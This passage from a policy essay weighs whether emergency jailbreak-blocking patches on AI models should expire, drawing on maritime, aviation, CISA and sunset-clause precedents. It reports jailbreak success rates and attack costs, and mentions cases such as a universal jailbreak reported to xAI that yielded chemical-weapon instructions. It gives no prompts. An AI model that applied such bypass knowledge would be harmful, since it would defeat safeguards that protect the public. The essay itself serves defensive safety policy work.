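The sample is too selective to support an estimate of how often patches stay. Five of the ten cases, counting the biology classifier, come from Anthropic, which publishes more than its competitors about its prompts and classifiers. The other five drew attention because they were funny, offensive or both. A dull filter that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a month would never make the news, and the block on Brian Hood's name became widely known only because a different name went viral. There may be thousands of such filters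 or hardly any. Companies may also remove many patches without announcing it, in which case the sample would overstate how often patches stay.

Most of these patches weren't aimed at attackers either. Only Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier was a response to a reported jailbreak of a model already in use, and that jailbreak had led a government to force the model off the market. Few developers will have as strong a reason to pay attention to a patch. When an engineer blocks an ordinary jailbreak within days of a report, there is no public record of what later happens to the patch.

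## What should expire, and when

If a patch's deadline passes before a replacement is ready, the developer could remove the patch, withdraw the model or the affected feature, narrow access in steps, or keep the patch if someone other than its author agrees to renew it. Premise 3 needs a rule for choosing among these options without doing more harm than the patch does.

### Four things that could happen at the deadline

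Removing a patch against a jailbreak is dangerous because it reopens the vulnerability. In Anthropic's early tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded with every classifier switched off. Removing a single patch would expose much less, but attackers would know exactly what to try. Old jailbreaks can also stay effective. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone who had saved a blocked prompt could reuse it as soon as the patch was removed.

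A patch can be removed once it has passed the removal test or the behaviour it prevents has stopped mattering. Somebody has to check that one of these is true, so a patch should never be removed just because a set date has arrived.

Withdrawing the model is the true counterpart of the maritime rule, under which the repair stays on and the permission to trade ends. But withdrawal affects every user. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, many people who had never asked it about computer security lost access. Withdrawal may also prevent less misuse than it seems to. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than 300 dollars. If an expiry rule took one of the better-protected models off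 the market, some of its users would move to a model with weaker safeguards, and malicious users would have the most reason to switch.

If a patch's main fault is that it blocks too much, withdrawing the model makes sense only as a threat. It would replace a filter that wrongly stops one session in 200 with a block on every session. Withdrawing a single feature, such as web browsing, is much less disruptive, but it helps only if the fault is confined to that feature.

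Narrowing access falls between these. CNAS includes identity checks in its range of responses, and a developer could start there, for instance by sending unverified customers' questions on the affected subject to an older model. If the replacement still wasn't ready a month later, the developer could stop answering those customers' questions on the subject. Most users would notice nothing, and the developer would lose a bit more business at each step. The restrictions would hurt people who have a good reason to ask but no credentials to show, such as students and hobbyists. The developer also has to build the identity checks before the deadline, since without them the restriction would be a partial withdrawal.

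Under renewal, users notice no change, but whoever wrote the patch no longer decides alone how long it stays. At present, developers mostly make that decision alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies set the timetable for updating safeguards unilaterally, even when an established outside tester has reported the problem. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. A reviewer would want to see the removal test, the count of harmless requests blocked and an explanation of why the replacement is late. A colleague from another team could do the review, but would still work for the same company.

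The reviewer must be able to refuse renewal, so a refusal needs a defined consequence. The natural arrangement is to keep the patch running whether or not the reviewer renews it. A refusal would instead narrow access to the model, with withdrawal of the model as a last resort for the worst faults. The developer would remove the patch only after a passed test.

### Dates, events and measurements

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to check, but it may come a week before a good replacement is ready or a year after the patch stopped being useful. A developer can also evade it by replacing the old filter the day before with a nearly identical one that has a new date, or by folding the patch into a larger classifier so that no separate patch is left to expire. The remedy is to attach the date to the fault instead of the patch. A condition of class specifies the damage that needs repair, so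 an owner who swaps one doubler for another presumably still has the same deadline.

Having a patch expire at the next model release is attractive because many real fixes arrive that way. This fails when the new model still has the old fault, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. FAR.AI's attackers, working at a low level of skill, got past that model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every subject tested. Developers also decide what counts as a release, so they can control whether a patch expires by calling the new version a new model or an update. Business customers often stay on an old model after its successor comes out, and the old model still needs the patch. A safer wording would be "until the first release that passes the removal test for this fault", with a fallback date in case no release passes.

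That wording uses a measured result as the trigger, which is closest to what people care about but also easiest to manipulate. A developer can lower its false-positive rate by redefining which requests count as harmless, much as Anthropic's policy change accounted for part of the fall in Fable 5.1's interventions. The rate can also fall without the model improving. If toxicologists stop using a model because it keeps refusing them, it will make fewer mistakes per million requests.

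Whether a new bypass ends a patch's approval has to depend on how much effort the bypass took or how much it unlocked, because there will always be a new bypass, and it can come very soon. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. According to CNAS, the UK's AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A rule that ended approval at the first bypass would end most approvals within the week.

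Such a trigger also penalises a developer for learning that its patch has failed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to acknowledge such reports. Starting a clock when a company acknowledges a report would give it another reason not to do so.

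Measurements by outsiders avoid some of this. FAR.AI's figure is the cost of a reliable attack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, so a developer can't do well on it just by blocking more. But all three measure the whole model, and one bad filter among dozens would hardly change the score. A reviewer could use them to notice that something is wrong, but would have to test a particular patch to decide what to do with it.

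No trigger is good enough by itself. Setting a date is the best way to make somebody decide, and measurements are the best guide to what they should decide. A new release or an easy new bypass can bring the decision forward.

### Anthropic's severity scale

The date should come sooner for a dangerous jailbreak than for a trivial one, which means that somebody has to grade them. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

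- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answer is nowhere, the scoring stops at CJS-0.
- *Breadth*: how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have the recipe.
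- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can get the recipe. A published technique gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

The total sets an initial level, which assessors may raise but not lower. Anthropic lists three reasons they might raise it: the model has produced something that is dangerous on its own, the jailbreak is much worse when combined with others that are still open, or a fix is unlikely soon because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.

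The rule against lowering the level makes it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing result, but the company can still score the axes low in the first place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks, and so have a reason to understate the ones that succeed. They suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include the overruling. Appeals would matter more if the level also set a deadline, because a company that rated a jailbreak too low would then gain time as well as protect its reputation.

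A jailbreak's level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. So a patch can become unnecessary without any repair to the model, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A jailbreak's level can also rise when somebody posts a secret technique online and its discoverability jumps. A reviewer should therefore rescore the jailbreak at every renewal, and the initial score should be a floor only for the assessment it belongs to.

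The Amazon technique would presumably have scored about zero for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same things. A rule based on the scale would have called for an early review of whether the classifier Anthropic built in response was worth keeping, given the harmless requests it blocked.

The draft has no such rule and sets no time limits. Anthropic's only related promise is about how soon it will start on a temporary fix for the worst jailbreaks, and it doesn't cover how soon a better fix must follow. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system too. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

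CNAS had suggested an alternative set of axes in June: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's, but depth has no counterpart. Depth is how far the jailbreak extends, whether to one answer, a long conversation or an agent carrying out a task over many steps. Leaving it out seems a real gap in Anthropic's scale, since an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much more than answer a question.

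Resilient Cyber raises a more general concern about using severity scores to set deadlines. Ordinary software flaws have had their own score, the CVSS, for about two decades, and US government agencies used it to set repair deadlines. It was a poor guide because it doesn't show whether anybody is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that takes such factors into account. For AI, the newsletter argues that a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot would be a disaster in a model that can operate a company's live systems.

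### Time limits by severity

The following table illustrates how time limits could be attached to the CJS levels. The numbers of days are invented, and nobody has proposed them.

| Level | First review | Later reviews | If the reviewer refuses to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | 30 days | None | The developer runs the removal test and takes the patch off |
| CJS-1 | 180 days | Every 180 days | The developer takes the patch off or submits it to normal release tests |
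| CJS-2 | 90 days | Every 90 days | Unverified customers get an older model on the affected subject |
| CJS-3 | 60 days | Every 60 days | Only verified customers can use the model on that subject |
| CJS-4 | 14 days | Every 30 days | The same limits at once, then withdrawal unless that would do more harm |

These are dates for reviews, not deadlines for the replacement. Assessors may raise a jailbreak's level because no fix is in sight. If a higher level meant less time to deliver the replacement, the faults that take longest to repair would have the shortest deadlines. Reviewing such a fault more often is reasonable, because a review doesn't require anyone to invent a repair.

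The table also leaves out whether anybody is using the jailbreak and what the model can do where customers have installed it. A reviewer should weigh both, because either could justify moving a patch up or down a row.

### A filter on ten million sessions a day

To compare the four outcomes, suppose a developer blocks a CJS-3 jailbreak with a new classifier. The model handles 10 million sessions a day, and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of them, or 50,000. Each wrong block costs the user an average of 50 cents in wasted time. Attackers try the jailbreak 250 times a day, and the classifier cuts their success rate from 41% to 1%, preventing 100 successes a day.

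Keeping the patch is worthwhile as long as

$$N f c < A\,(s_0 - s_1)\,H$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions a day, $f$ the extra share wrongly blocked, $c$ the cost of a wrong block, $A$ the number of attempts a day, $s_0$ and $s_1$ the success rates without and with the patch, and $H$ the average harm done by a successful attempt. The left side comes to 25,000 dollars a day and the right side to 100 times $H$. The two sides are equal, and the patch breaks even, when

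$$H^{*}=\frac{N f c}{A\,(s_0-s_1)}=\frac{25{,}000}{100}=250 \text{ dollars}$$

Most successful jailbreaks probably do no harm, because the person was only curious or the answer was useless. Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. Anthropic found that certain techniques cut a model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. The average harm per success, $H$, therefore depends almost entirely on rare disasters, and nobody can estimate their odds to within a factor of ten. If one success in a million leads to a billion dollars of damage, $H$ is 1,000 dollars, and removing the patch would save 25,000 dollars a day but add 100,000 dollars a day in expected damage. If it is one in ten million, $H$ is 100 dollars and the patch costs more than it saves.

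$H$ should count only the harm that attackers couldn't have done with another tool, which is what the capability-gain axis measures. That is why a patch against a CJS-0 jailbreak is so hard to justify. The formula also shows that a developer can make a patch more acceptable by lowering the cost of a wrong block, as well as by improving the classifier. If sending blocked requests to an older model cuts that cost to 10 cents, the break-even harm falls from 250 dollars to 50.

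On day 60 the replacement isn't ready. To compare all four outcomes, suppose that 200,000 sessions a day involve the affected subject and three-quarters come from unverified customers. Narrowing access blocks those customers from the subject, keeps the patch on for everyone else and cuts the attempts to 10 a day. Withdrawal costs 50 cents per lost session. The table gives the total daily cost to users and victims, in dollars.

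| Average harm of a success | Renew the patch | Remove the patch | Narrow access | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,250 | 10,250 | 81,260 | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 27,500 | 102,500 | 81,350 | 5 million |
| 100,000 | 275,000 | 10.3 million | 91,250 | 5 million |
| 100 million | 250 million | 10.3 billion | 10.1 million | 5 million |

Each outcome is the cheapest in one of the rows. Removal is cheapest when the average harm is below 250 dollars, renewal from there to about 23,000 dollars, and narrowing access from there to about 49 million dollars. For the average to reach 49 million, roughly one success in 20 would have to cause a billion-dollar disaster. On these numbers, a developer that withdrew a popular model below that level would do more harm than good.

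Renewal is best over a fairly wide range of $H$, which helps when nobody knows $H$. But that range depends on the patch still working. If by day 60 attackers have found altered versions of the attack that get through 20% of the time, narrowing access becomes better once the average harm passes about 1,200 dollars. The reviewer therefore needs fresh attack results rather than those from the day the patch went in.

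At day 60, the reviewer can also ask for an improved patch. By then the existing one has wrongly blocked 3 million sessions. Suppose a better classifier would cost $1 million to build and would cut the extra false positives from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would save users $20,000 worth of time a day, which would cover the cost in 50 days. But the developer doesn't pay for its users' wasted time. If it loses only a tenth of that amount in cancelled subscriptions, it would need 500 days to recover the cost, and by then it will probably have moved on to another model. The developer would therefore have little commercial reason to build the classifier by itself, but the reviewer can make renewal conditional on the improvement.

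Premise 3 holds up under this test, provided that renewal is the first option and the patch is never removed by default. The sums treat users' wasted minutes and the losses of an attack's victims as interchangeable. Some people would reasonably give the victims more weight, which would favour renewing the patch or narrowing access.

### Objections to deadlines

A deadline could push a team into releasing a retrained model that it would otherwise have held back. This is a serious objection, because a bad round of training can spoil all of a model's answers, not just some of them as a bad filter does. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without a deadline of this sort, and a deadline could easily lead to something worse. The best protection is that only a decision is due on day 60. A replacement would still have to pass the developer's normal release tests, and the reviewer should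 treat failure as a good reason to renew the patch. Some pressure would remain, since a manager who expected the reviewer to refuse renewal might well hurry the engineers.

The objection is weaker for filters than for training. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, because those methods fit an emergency patch, while the efforts Google describes fit a permanent replacement. It would be a mistake to give the patch and the replacement the same deadline.

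Publishing an expiry date might also help attackers. If the patch came off on that date, they could just wait. If the patch stayed on, attackers would learn only that the model has an unrepaired fault and when a reviewer will look at the patch, but any description of the fault would hint at where to try. The developer could therefore publish the date and the severity level, and give the technique only to the reviewer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar for jailbreak reports in general. Under their proposal, an embargo gives the developer reasonable time for a fix, and the report is then published with credit to the finder and statistics on how long each fix took. A review ought to take place shortly before an embargo ends, because the technique becomes much easier to obtain that day.

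Renewal may become routine. The common maritime procedure allows this, since it lets a classification society postpone a repair repeatedly. Busy reviewers find it easier to sign than to refuse, especially when the patch has caused no scandal. To guard against this, each renewal could require more than the last. A colleague could approve the first using the existing tests. The second might require tests with new attacks and a new count of wrongly blocked requests, and the third might require an outside reviewer. The developer could also publish how many times it has renewed each patch.

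Another precaution is to keep the list of patches to review short. A large developer may have hundreds of small rules and filters, and a reviewer who had to approve them all would soon stop reading them. In the illustration above, reviews could be limited to patches at CJS-2 or higher, plus any patch that blocks more than a set number of harmless requests a day.

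## Whether deadlines get temporary fixes replaced

Premise 4 is that a deadline would get emergency patches replaced, not just renewed. No AI company is known to have tried one, but airlines, chemical plants, government IT departments and parliaments have worked with time limits on temporary arrangements for decades. The ideal evidence would compare two similar groups of temporary fixes, only one of which had deadlines. None of these fields offers quite that, but US rules on software flaws come closest because they bind only federal agencies, so others with the same flaws can take longer.

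### Flying with a broken part

An airliner must normally have everything in working order before it flies. A minimum equipment list (MEL) names items that may be out of order for a limited time and sets conditions for flying without them. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives the example of a landing light on an aircraft that won't fly at night. Wings and engines are never on the list. Each airline writes its own MEL, usually from a master list for the type of aircraft, and submits it to the FAA for approval.

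Each item's repair category sets its deadline. The airline has 3 days to repair a category B item, 10 days for category C and 120 days for category D, counted from the day after somebody records the fault. Each category A item has its own limit. A US airline with the FAA's standing permission can extend a B or C deadline once, by no more than the original period, if it tells the FAA within 24 hours. That airline can therefore leave a category C fault unrepaired for up to 20 days without asking the FAA, but any longer delay needs the FAA's agreement. It can't extend A or D deadlines by itself. European rules allow one extension for categories B, C and D, and only if events beyond the airline's control prevented the repair.

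An aircraft that no longer meets the terms of the list is not airworthy, so the airline can't legally fly it. This ban doesn't depend on a penalty, though one may follow. In 2008 the FAA proposed to fine American Airlines $7.1 million, partly for flying two aircraft after deferring autopilot repairs under the wrong item of its list.

All US airlines work under these limits, so there is no group without deadlines to compare them with. The repairs are also unusually easy to schedule. The manufacturer has already designed the part and the regulator has approved it, so a 10-day limit covers only finding and fitting it. Airlines would probably make most of these repairs fairly soon anyway, since a broken item restricts how they can use the aircraft. An AI developer may have a similar reason to replace a clumsy filter without a deadline.

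### A permanent repair that hid the damage

On 25 May 2002, China Airlines Flight 611, a Boeing 747 flying from Taiwan to Hong Kong, broke up as it approached cruising altitude, killing all 225 people on board. In its official investigation report, *In-Flight Breakup Over the Taiwan Strait Northeast of Makung, Penghu Island* (2005), Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council traced the break-up to the underside of the rear fuselage, where the tail had struck a runway 22 years earlier.

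According to the investigators' account, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2005), the airline flew the aircraft home unpressurised on 7 February 1980, the same day as that strike. It made a temporary repair the next day and a permanent one between 23 and 26 May. On paper, this is what an expiry rule is supposed to produce, because the aircraft made one restricted trip to a place that could repair it and the airline replaced the temporary repair in under four months.

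But the permanent repair did not follow Boeing's repair manual. The mechanics riveted a sheet of aluminium, called a doubler, over the damage without first removing the scratched skin. FAA's *Boeing 747-200*, the regulator's account of the accident, describes how cracks spread from the scratches over years of flights until the airframe failed. The doubler also covered the place where the cracks were growing. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-209B B-18255, Saturday 25 May 2002* reproduces the official findings, which include that maintenance inspections detected neither the ineffective repair nor the cracks beneath it.

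One accident can't show how often permanent repairs are bad, but it does show how a deadline could be met and still leave the fault in place. Once the airline had recorded the repair as permanent, nobody had to come back to the damage. If the airline had kept calling the repair temporary, it would at least have had a reason to look underneath. An AI developer could make the same mistake by retraining a model until a jailbreak stops working in its tests and then closing the case, so the removal test matters more than the deadline.

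### The pipe at Flixborough

Nypro's chemical works at Flixborough, in north Lincolnshire, made an ingredient of nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed through six large reactors in a row. In late March 1974 staff found a crack about two metres long in the fifth. Workers had been spraying that reactor with cooling water as an improvised fix for a smaller leak. The Court of Inquiry, in *The Flixborough Disaster* (1975), blamed nitrates in the water for the crack, so the first improvised fix had created the need for a second.

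Nypro removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a 20-inch pipe. Since the reactors on either side stood at different heights, the pipe had two bends, with flexible bellows at each end and scaffolding underneath. The staff drew it full size in chalk on the workshop floor but didn't calculate how the bends would strain the bellows. Nobody on site was qualified to notice the omission, because the works engineer had left and Nypro had not replaced him. The plant restarted on 1 April. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. Some engineers have since argued that another pipe failed first, but the court's explanation remains the standard one.

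An expiry date would probably not have helped at Flixborough, a favourite example of the danger of temporary changes. The pipe had been in service for only two months, and a plant manager could easily have set its expiry at three months. Nypro needed a competent engineer to check the design before the restart. AI patches also need some checking on the first day, however soon the first review is.

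In 1992 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued a standard on managing dangerous chemicals. Before changing a process, a company must now consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, who has to authorise it and the "necessary time period" for it. In its accompanying guidance, OSHA warns that temporary changes tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. It advises companies to set and monitor a time limit, and to return the equipment to its original or designed condition afterwards.

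OSHA sets no maximum length for a temporary change, so the company that wants the change also chooses how long it will last. There seem to be no good figures on how many temporary changes companies remove on time. Accident rates from before and after the 1992 standard wouldn't show the effect of deadlines, because the standard introduced more than a dozen requirements at once, from worker training to emergency planning.

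### Deadlines for fixing known software flaws

US federal agencies have had deadlines for fixing software since 2015, and outsiders have measured the results. The first rule gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that government scanners found in their internet-facing systems. The US government's audit office, the GAO, reviewed that rule in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020).

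| Year under the 30-day rule | Critical flaws fixed on time | Median days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 |

Officials attributed the fall in the fourth year to a 35-day government shutdown, which sent home many of the people who did the repairs and left fewer staff to meet the same deadline. The figures lack a baseline from before 2015, so some of the early improvement may have come from clearing out old flaws or from agencies getting used to the scans.

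A 2016 rule on firewalls and other network devices had a much worse result. Agencies had 45 days to secure the affected devices, but they had secured only about half after six months and reported finishing in October 2018, about two years late. The devices were inside the agencies' own networks, where the government's scanners couldn't detect them, so nobody outside checked the reports. Many of the devices were also too old to update and had to be replaced, which takes longer than installing new software, so the outside check may not explain the difference between the two rules.

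Officials could also relax their own targets. MeriTalk reported that in fiscal year 2018 only 52% of agencies fixed high-severity and critical flaws on time, against a goal of 80%. The government lowered the next year's goal to 70%, but it also cut the time limit for critical flaws from 30 days to 15.

In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, began a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The directive that created it, *BOD 22-01*, normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw and six months to fix one first recorded before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, so an agency that couldn't fix a system in time had to take it off the network. The rules were milder in practice, because agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*).

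The security company Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations to see how fast they fixed these flaws. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports a median of 174 days for flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for others. The deadlines bound only federal agencies, a tiny part of the sample, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as the publicity of being in the catalogue or the seriousness of the flaws. About 60% of the catalogued flaws that Bitsight tracked were critical, compared with 30% of the rest. Among flaws of medium severity, the catalogued ones took almost as long to fix as the others.

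A fairer test compares federal agencies with other organisations on the same catalogued flaws. Agencies were 63% more likely to meet the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week limit, agencies fixed 54% on time and other organisations 34%, so even the agencies missed the deadline on nearly half. The gap between the two groups is perhaps the best single estimate of what a binding deadline adds. Part of it may be due to size, because Edwards also found that larger organisations repair their systems faster, and many federal agencies are large.

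CISA's figures support this. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of catalogued flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies. It fell by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans but did not have to act on them. The gap is a rough measure of the obligation's effect, though CISA was assessing its own programme and the second group had volunteered.

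Since then, flaws have multiplied faster than people can fix them. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop, they fully fixed 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that the organisations closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the total number of cases had grown by 78%. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied the data and argues for automated repair, so he has a reason to stress that people can't keep up. Even so, the figures are a good reason to limit deadlines to the worst faults.

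CISA has drawn a similar conclusion. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) announced a new directive, BOD 26-04, which tells agencies to hurry with the most dangerous flaws and lets them put off the rest. It revokes the 2021 directive and an earlier one, and ExecutiveGov lists the four things that determine urgency:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue
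- whether attackers can fully automate its use
- how much control they would gain

Agencies have three days to patch a flaw that scores worst on all four, and must also check whether attackers have already used it. Other flaws get 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that agencies with especially difficult cases should contact CISA. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the schedule, and FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, has made matching rules mandatory by the same date. It is too early for results, but very short limits are already in use. On Tuesday 27 October,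 DiMolfetta (2026) reported an order concerning PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

All these deadlines apply to the people who install a fix. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only when a clear remedy exists, whereas an AI developer under an expiry rule would first have to develop one. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets this harder kind of deadline. It gives the maker 90 days to produce a fix and then publishes the details, with a short grace period if a fix is nearly ready. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. The makers fixed 93% of them, and the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years.

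Project Zero has no comparison group either, and software makers in general may have been getting faster at fixing flaws. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) had already compared disclosed and undisclosed flaws. Software makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. The main reason for caution is that flaws that become public may differ from those that stay secret. Penalizing AI developers the same way would also be risky, because publishing an unfixed jailbreak makes it available to everyone.

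### Code that its own authors called a hack

Programmers often leave comments admitting that part of their code is a hack or a temporary workaround. They rarely attach a date, so these comments give some idea of what happens to temporary fixes without deadlines.

Potdar and Shihab (2014), in *An Exploratory Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, searched four large open-source projects for such comments. Developers had eventually removed between 26% and 63% of them, depending on the project. Maldonado and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, found a higher rate in five other projects, about 74% on average. The median life of the removed comments ranged from 18 days in one project to 173 in another. These medians understate how long such comments last, because they leave out the ones that were still there when the study ended. The person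 who removed a workaround was often the one who had written it, so workarounds may last longer at a company whose engineers move on to the next model.

A comment can also disappear without anyone repairing the code. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) found in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a Real Removal?* that between 20% and 50% of the comments disappeared by accident, when developers deleted the whole function or class around them. Patches may disappear in much the same way when an AI company rewrites a system prompt from scratch.

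Some programmers write an expiry condition in a code comment. Maipradit and colleagues (2020), in *Wait for It*, read 333 code comments and identified a class in which the programmer was waiting for a particular event, such as a fix to someone else's software. They built a program to detect these comments and identify the event, as a step towards telling developers when they could act. A condition written only in a comment is easy to forget, and nobody gets a reminder when the event occurs.

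These studies give some reason not to assume that temporary fixes always stay in place. Comparing them with CISA's figures can't show the effect of deadlines, though, because a clumsy line of code and a flaw that attackers are using differ in almost every way that affects how soon somebody fixes them.

### Laws with an end date

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Governments often accept one in return for emergency powers. Within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974, Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, whose powers were to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them for a quarter of a century, until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them with permanent ones.

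Under a 1976 law, US national emergencies also end after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept it in force for more than 45 years. The law also required Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, which for decades it almost never did. Although the time limit is short and automatic, the president, who holds the emergency powers, can renew them with a signature.

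The record of the Patriot Act is more mixed. In 2001 Congress gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an end date of December 2005. It later made 14 permanent and kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the two houses and the president couldn't agree on terms. When an extension was due in 2015, opponents used the deadline to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which they knew about because Edward Snowden had leaked documents describing it two years earlier. Congress had already voted for several extensions before the public knew about the programme.

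Canada let two police powers from its 2001 anti-terrorism law lapse in 2007, after five years. The government wanted to keep them but had no majority, and the opposition voted them down. The lapse had little effect because the police had barely used either power. Parliament brought both back in 2013.

These are famous cases, and writers on emergency powers tend to choose the ones that lasted. A broader sample comes from the United States, where 36 states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that would close public agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, found that 12 of those states had since repealed or suspended these laws. The reviews took a lot of time, and legislatures renewed most of the agencies anyway.

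A long run of renewals doesn't prove that the reviews failed. The conflict in Northern Ireland lasted for most of the British act's life, so even a careful Parliament might have renewed it each time. We also can't observe which laws would have passed without a sunset clause. Some of the harshest powers may have passed only because their supporters could promise that they were temporary. An AI developer could likewise use an expiry date to defend a patch that it shouldn't ship.

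### What the successful deadlines had in common

| Arrangement | Who can allow more time | What happens at the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equipment list, categories B and C | The airline once, then the FAA | The aircraft can't legally fly | No comparison group |
| 30-day rule for federal agencies, 2015 | Nobody; late agencies send monthly plans | Government scans show the flaw is still there | 58–87% of critical flaws fixed on time |
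| 45-day rule for network devices, 2016 | Nobody; late agencies send monthly plans | Agencies report on themselves | Finished about two years late |
| Project Zero's 90 days | Google | Google publishes the flaw | 93% fixed |
| Temporary changes at US chemical plants | The company | Whatever the company has decided | Unknown |
| US national emergencies | The president | The emergency ends | Iran emergency renewed for over 45 years |

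Making the limit short seems to matter least. The one-year limit on presidential emergencies hasn't stopped the Iran emergency from lasting through later presidencies, and a three-day limit won't help an agency that lacks the staff to meet it. A short limit does lead to an early decision, which is useful when someone independent makes it.

Outside checks have better support, from the government's scans and from the gap between federal agencies and everyone else. All of this evidence is imperfect, but Flight 611 shows why a check is useful even when the deadline has been met. Checks also distinguish flaws that have been repaired from those an agency only reports as repaired.

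An automatic consequence works when it falls on whoever could have made the repair and that party can't cancel it alone. Grounding an aircraft and suspending a ship's class both meet these conditions. The expiry of a president's emergency declaration doesn't meet the second, because the president can renew the emergency alone. Agencies missed many deadlines under CISA's rule to disconnect unrepaired systems, which looked as strict as grounding but carried no penalty for ignoring it.

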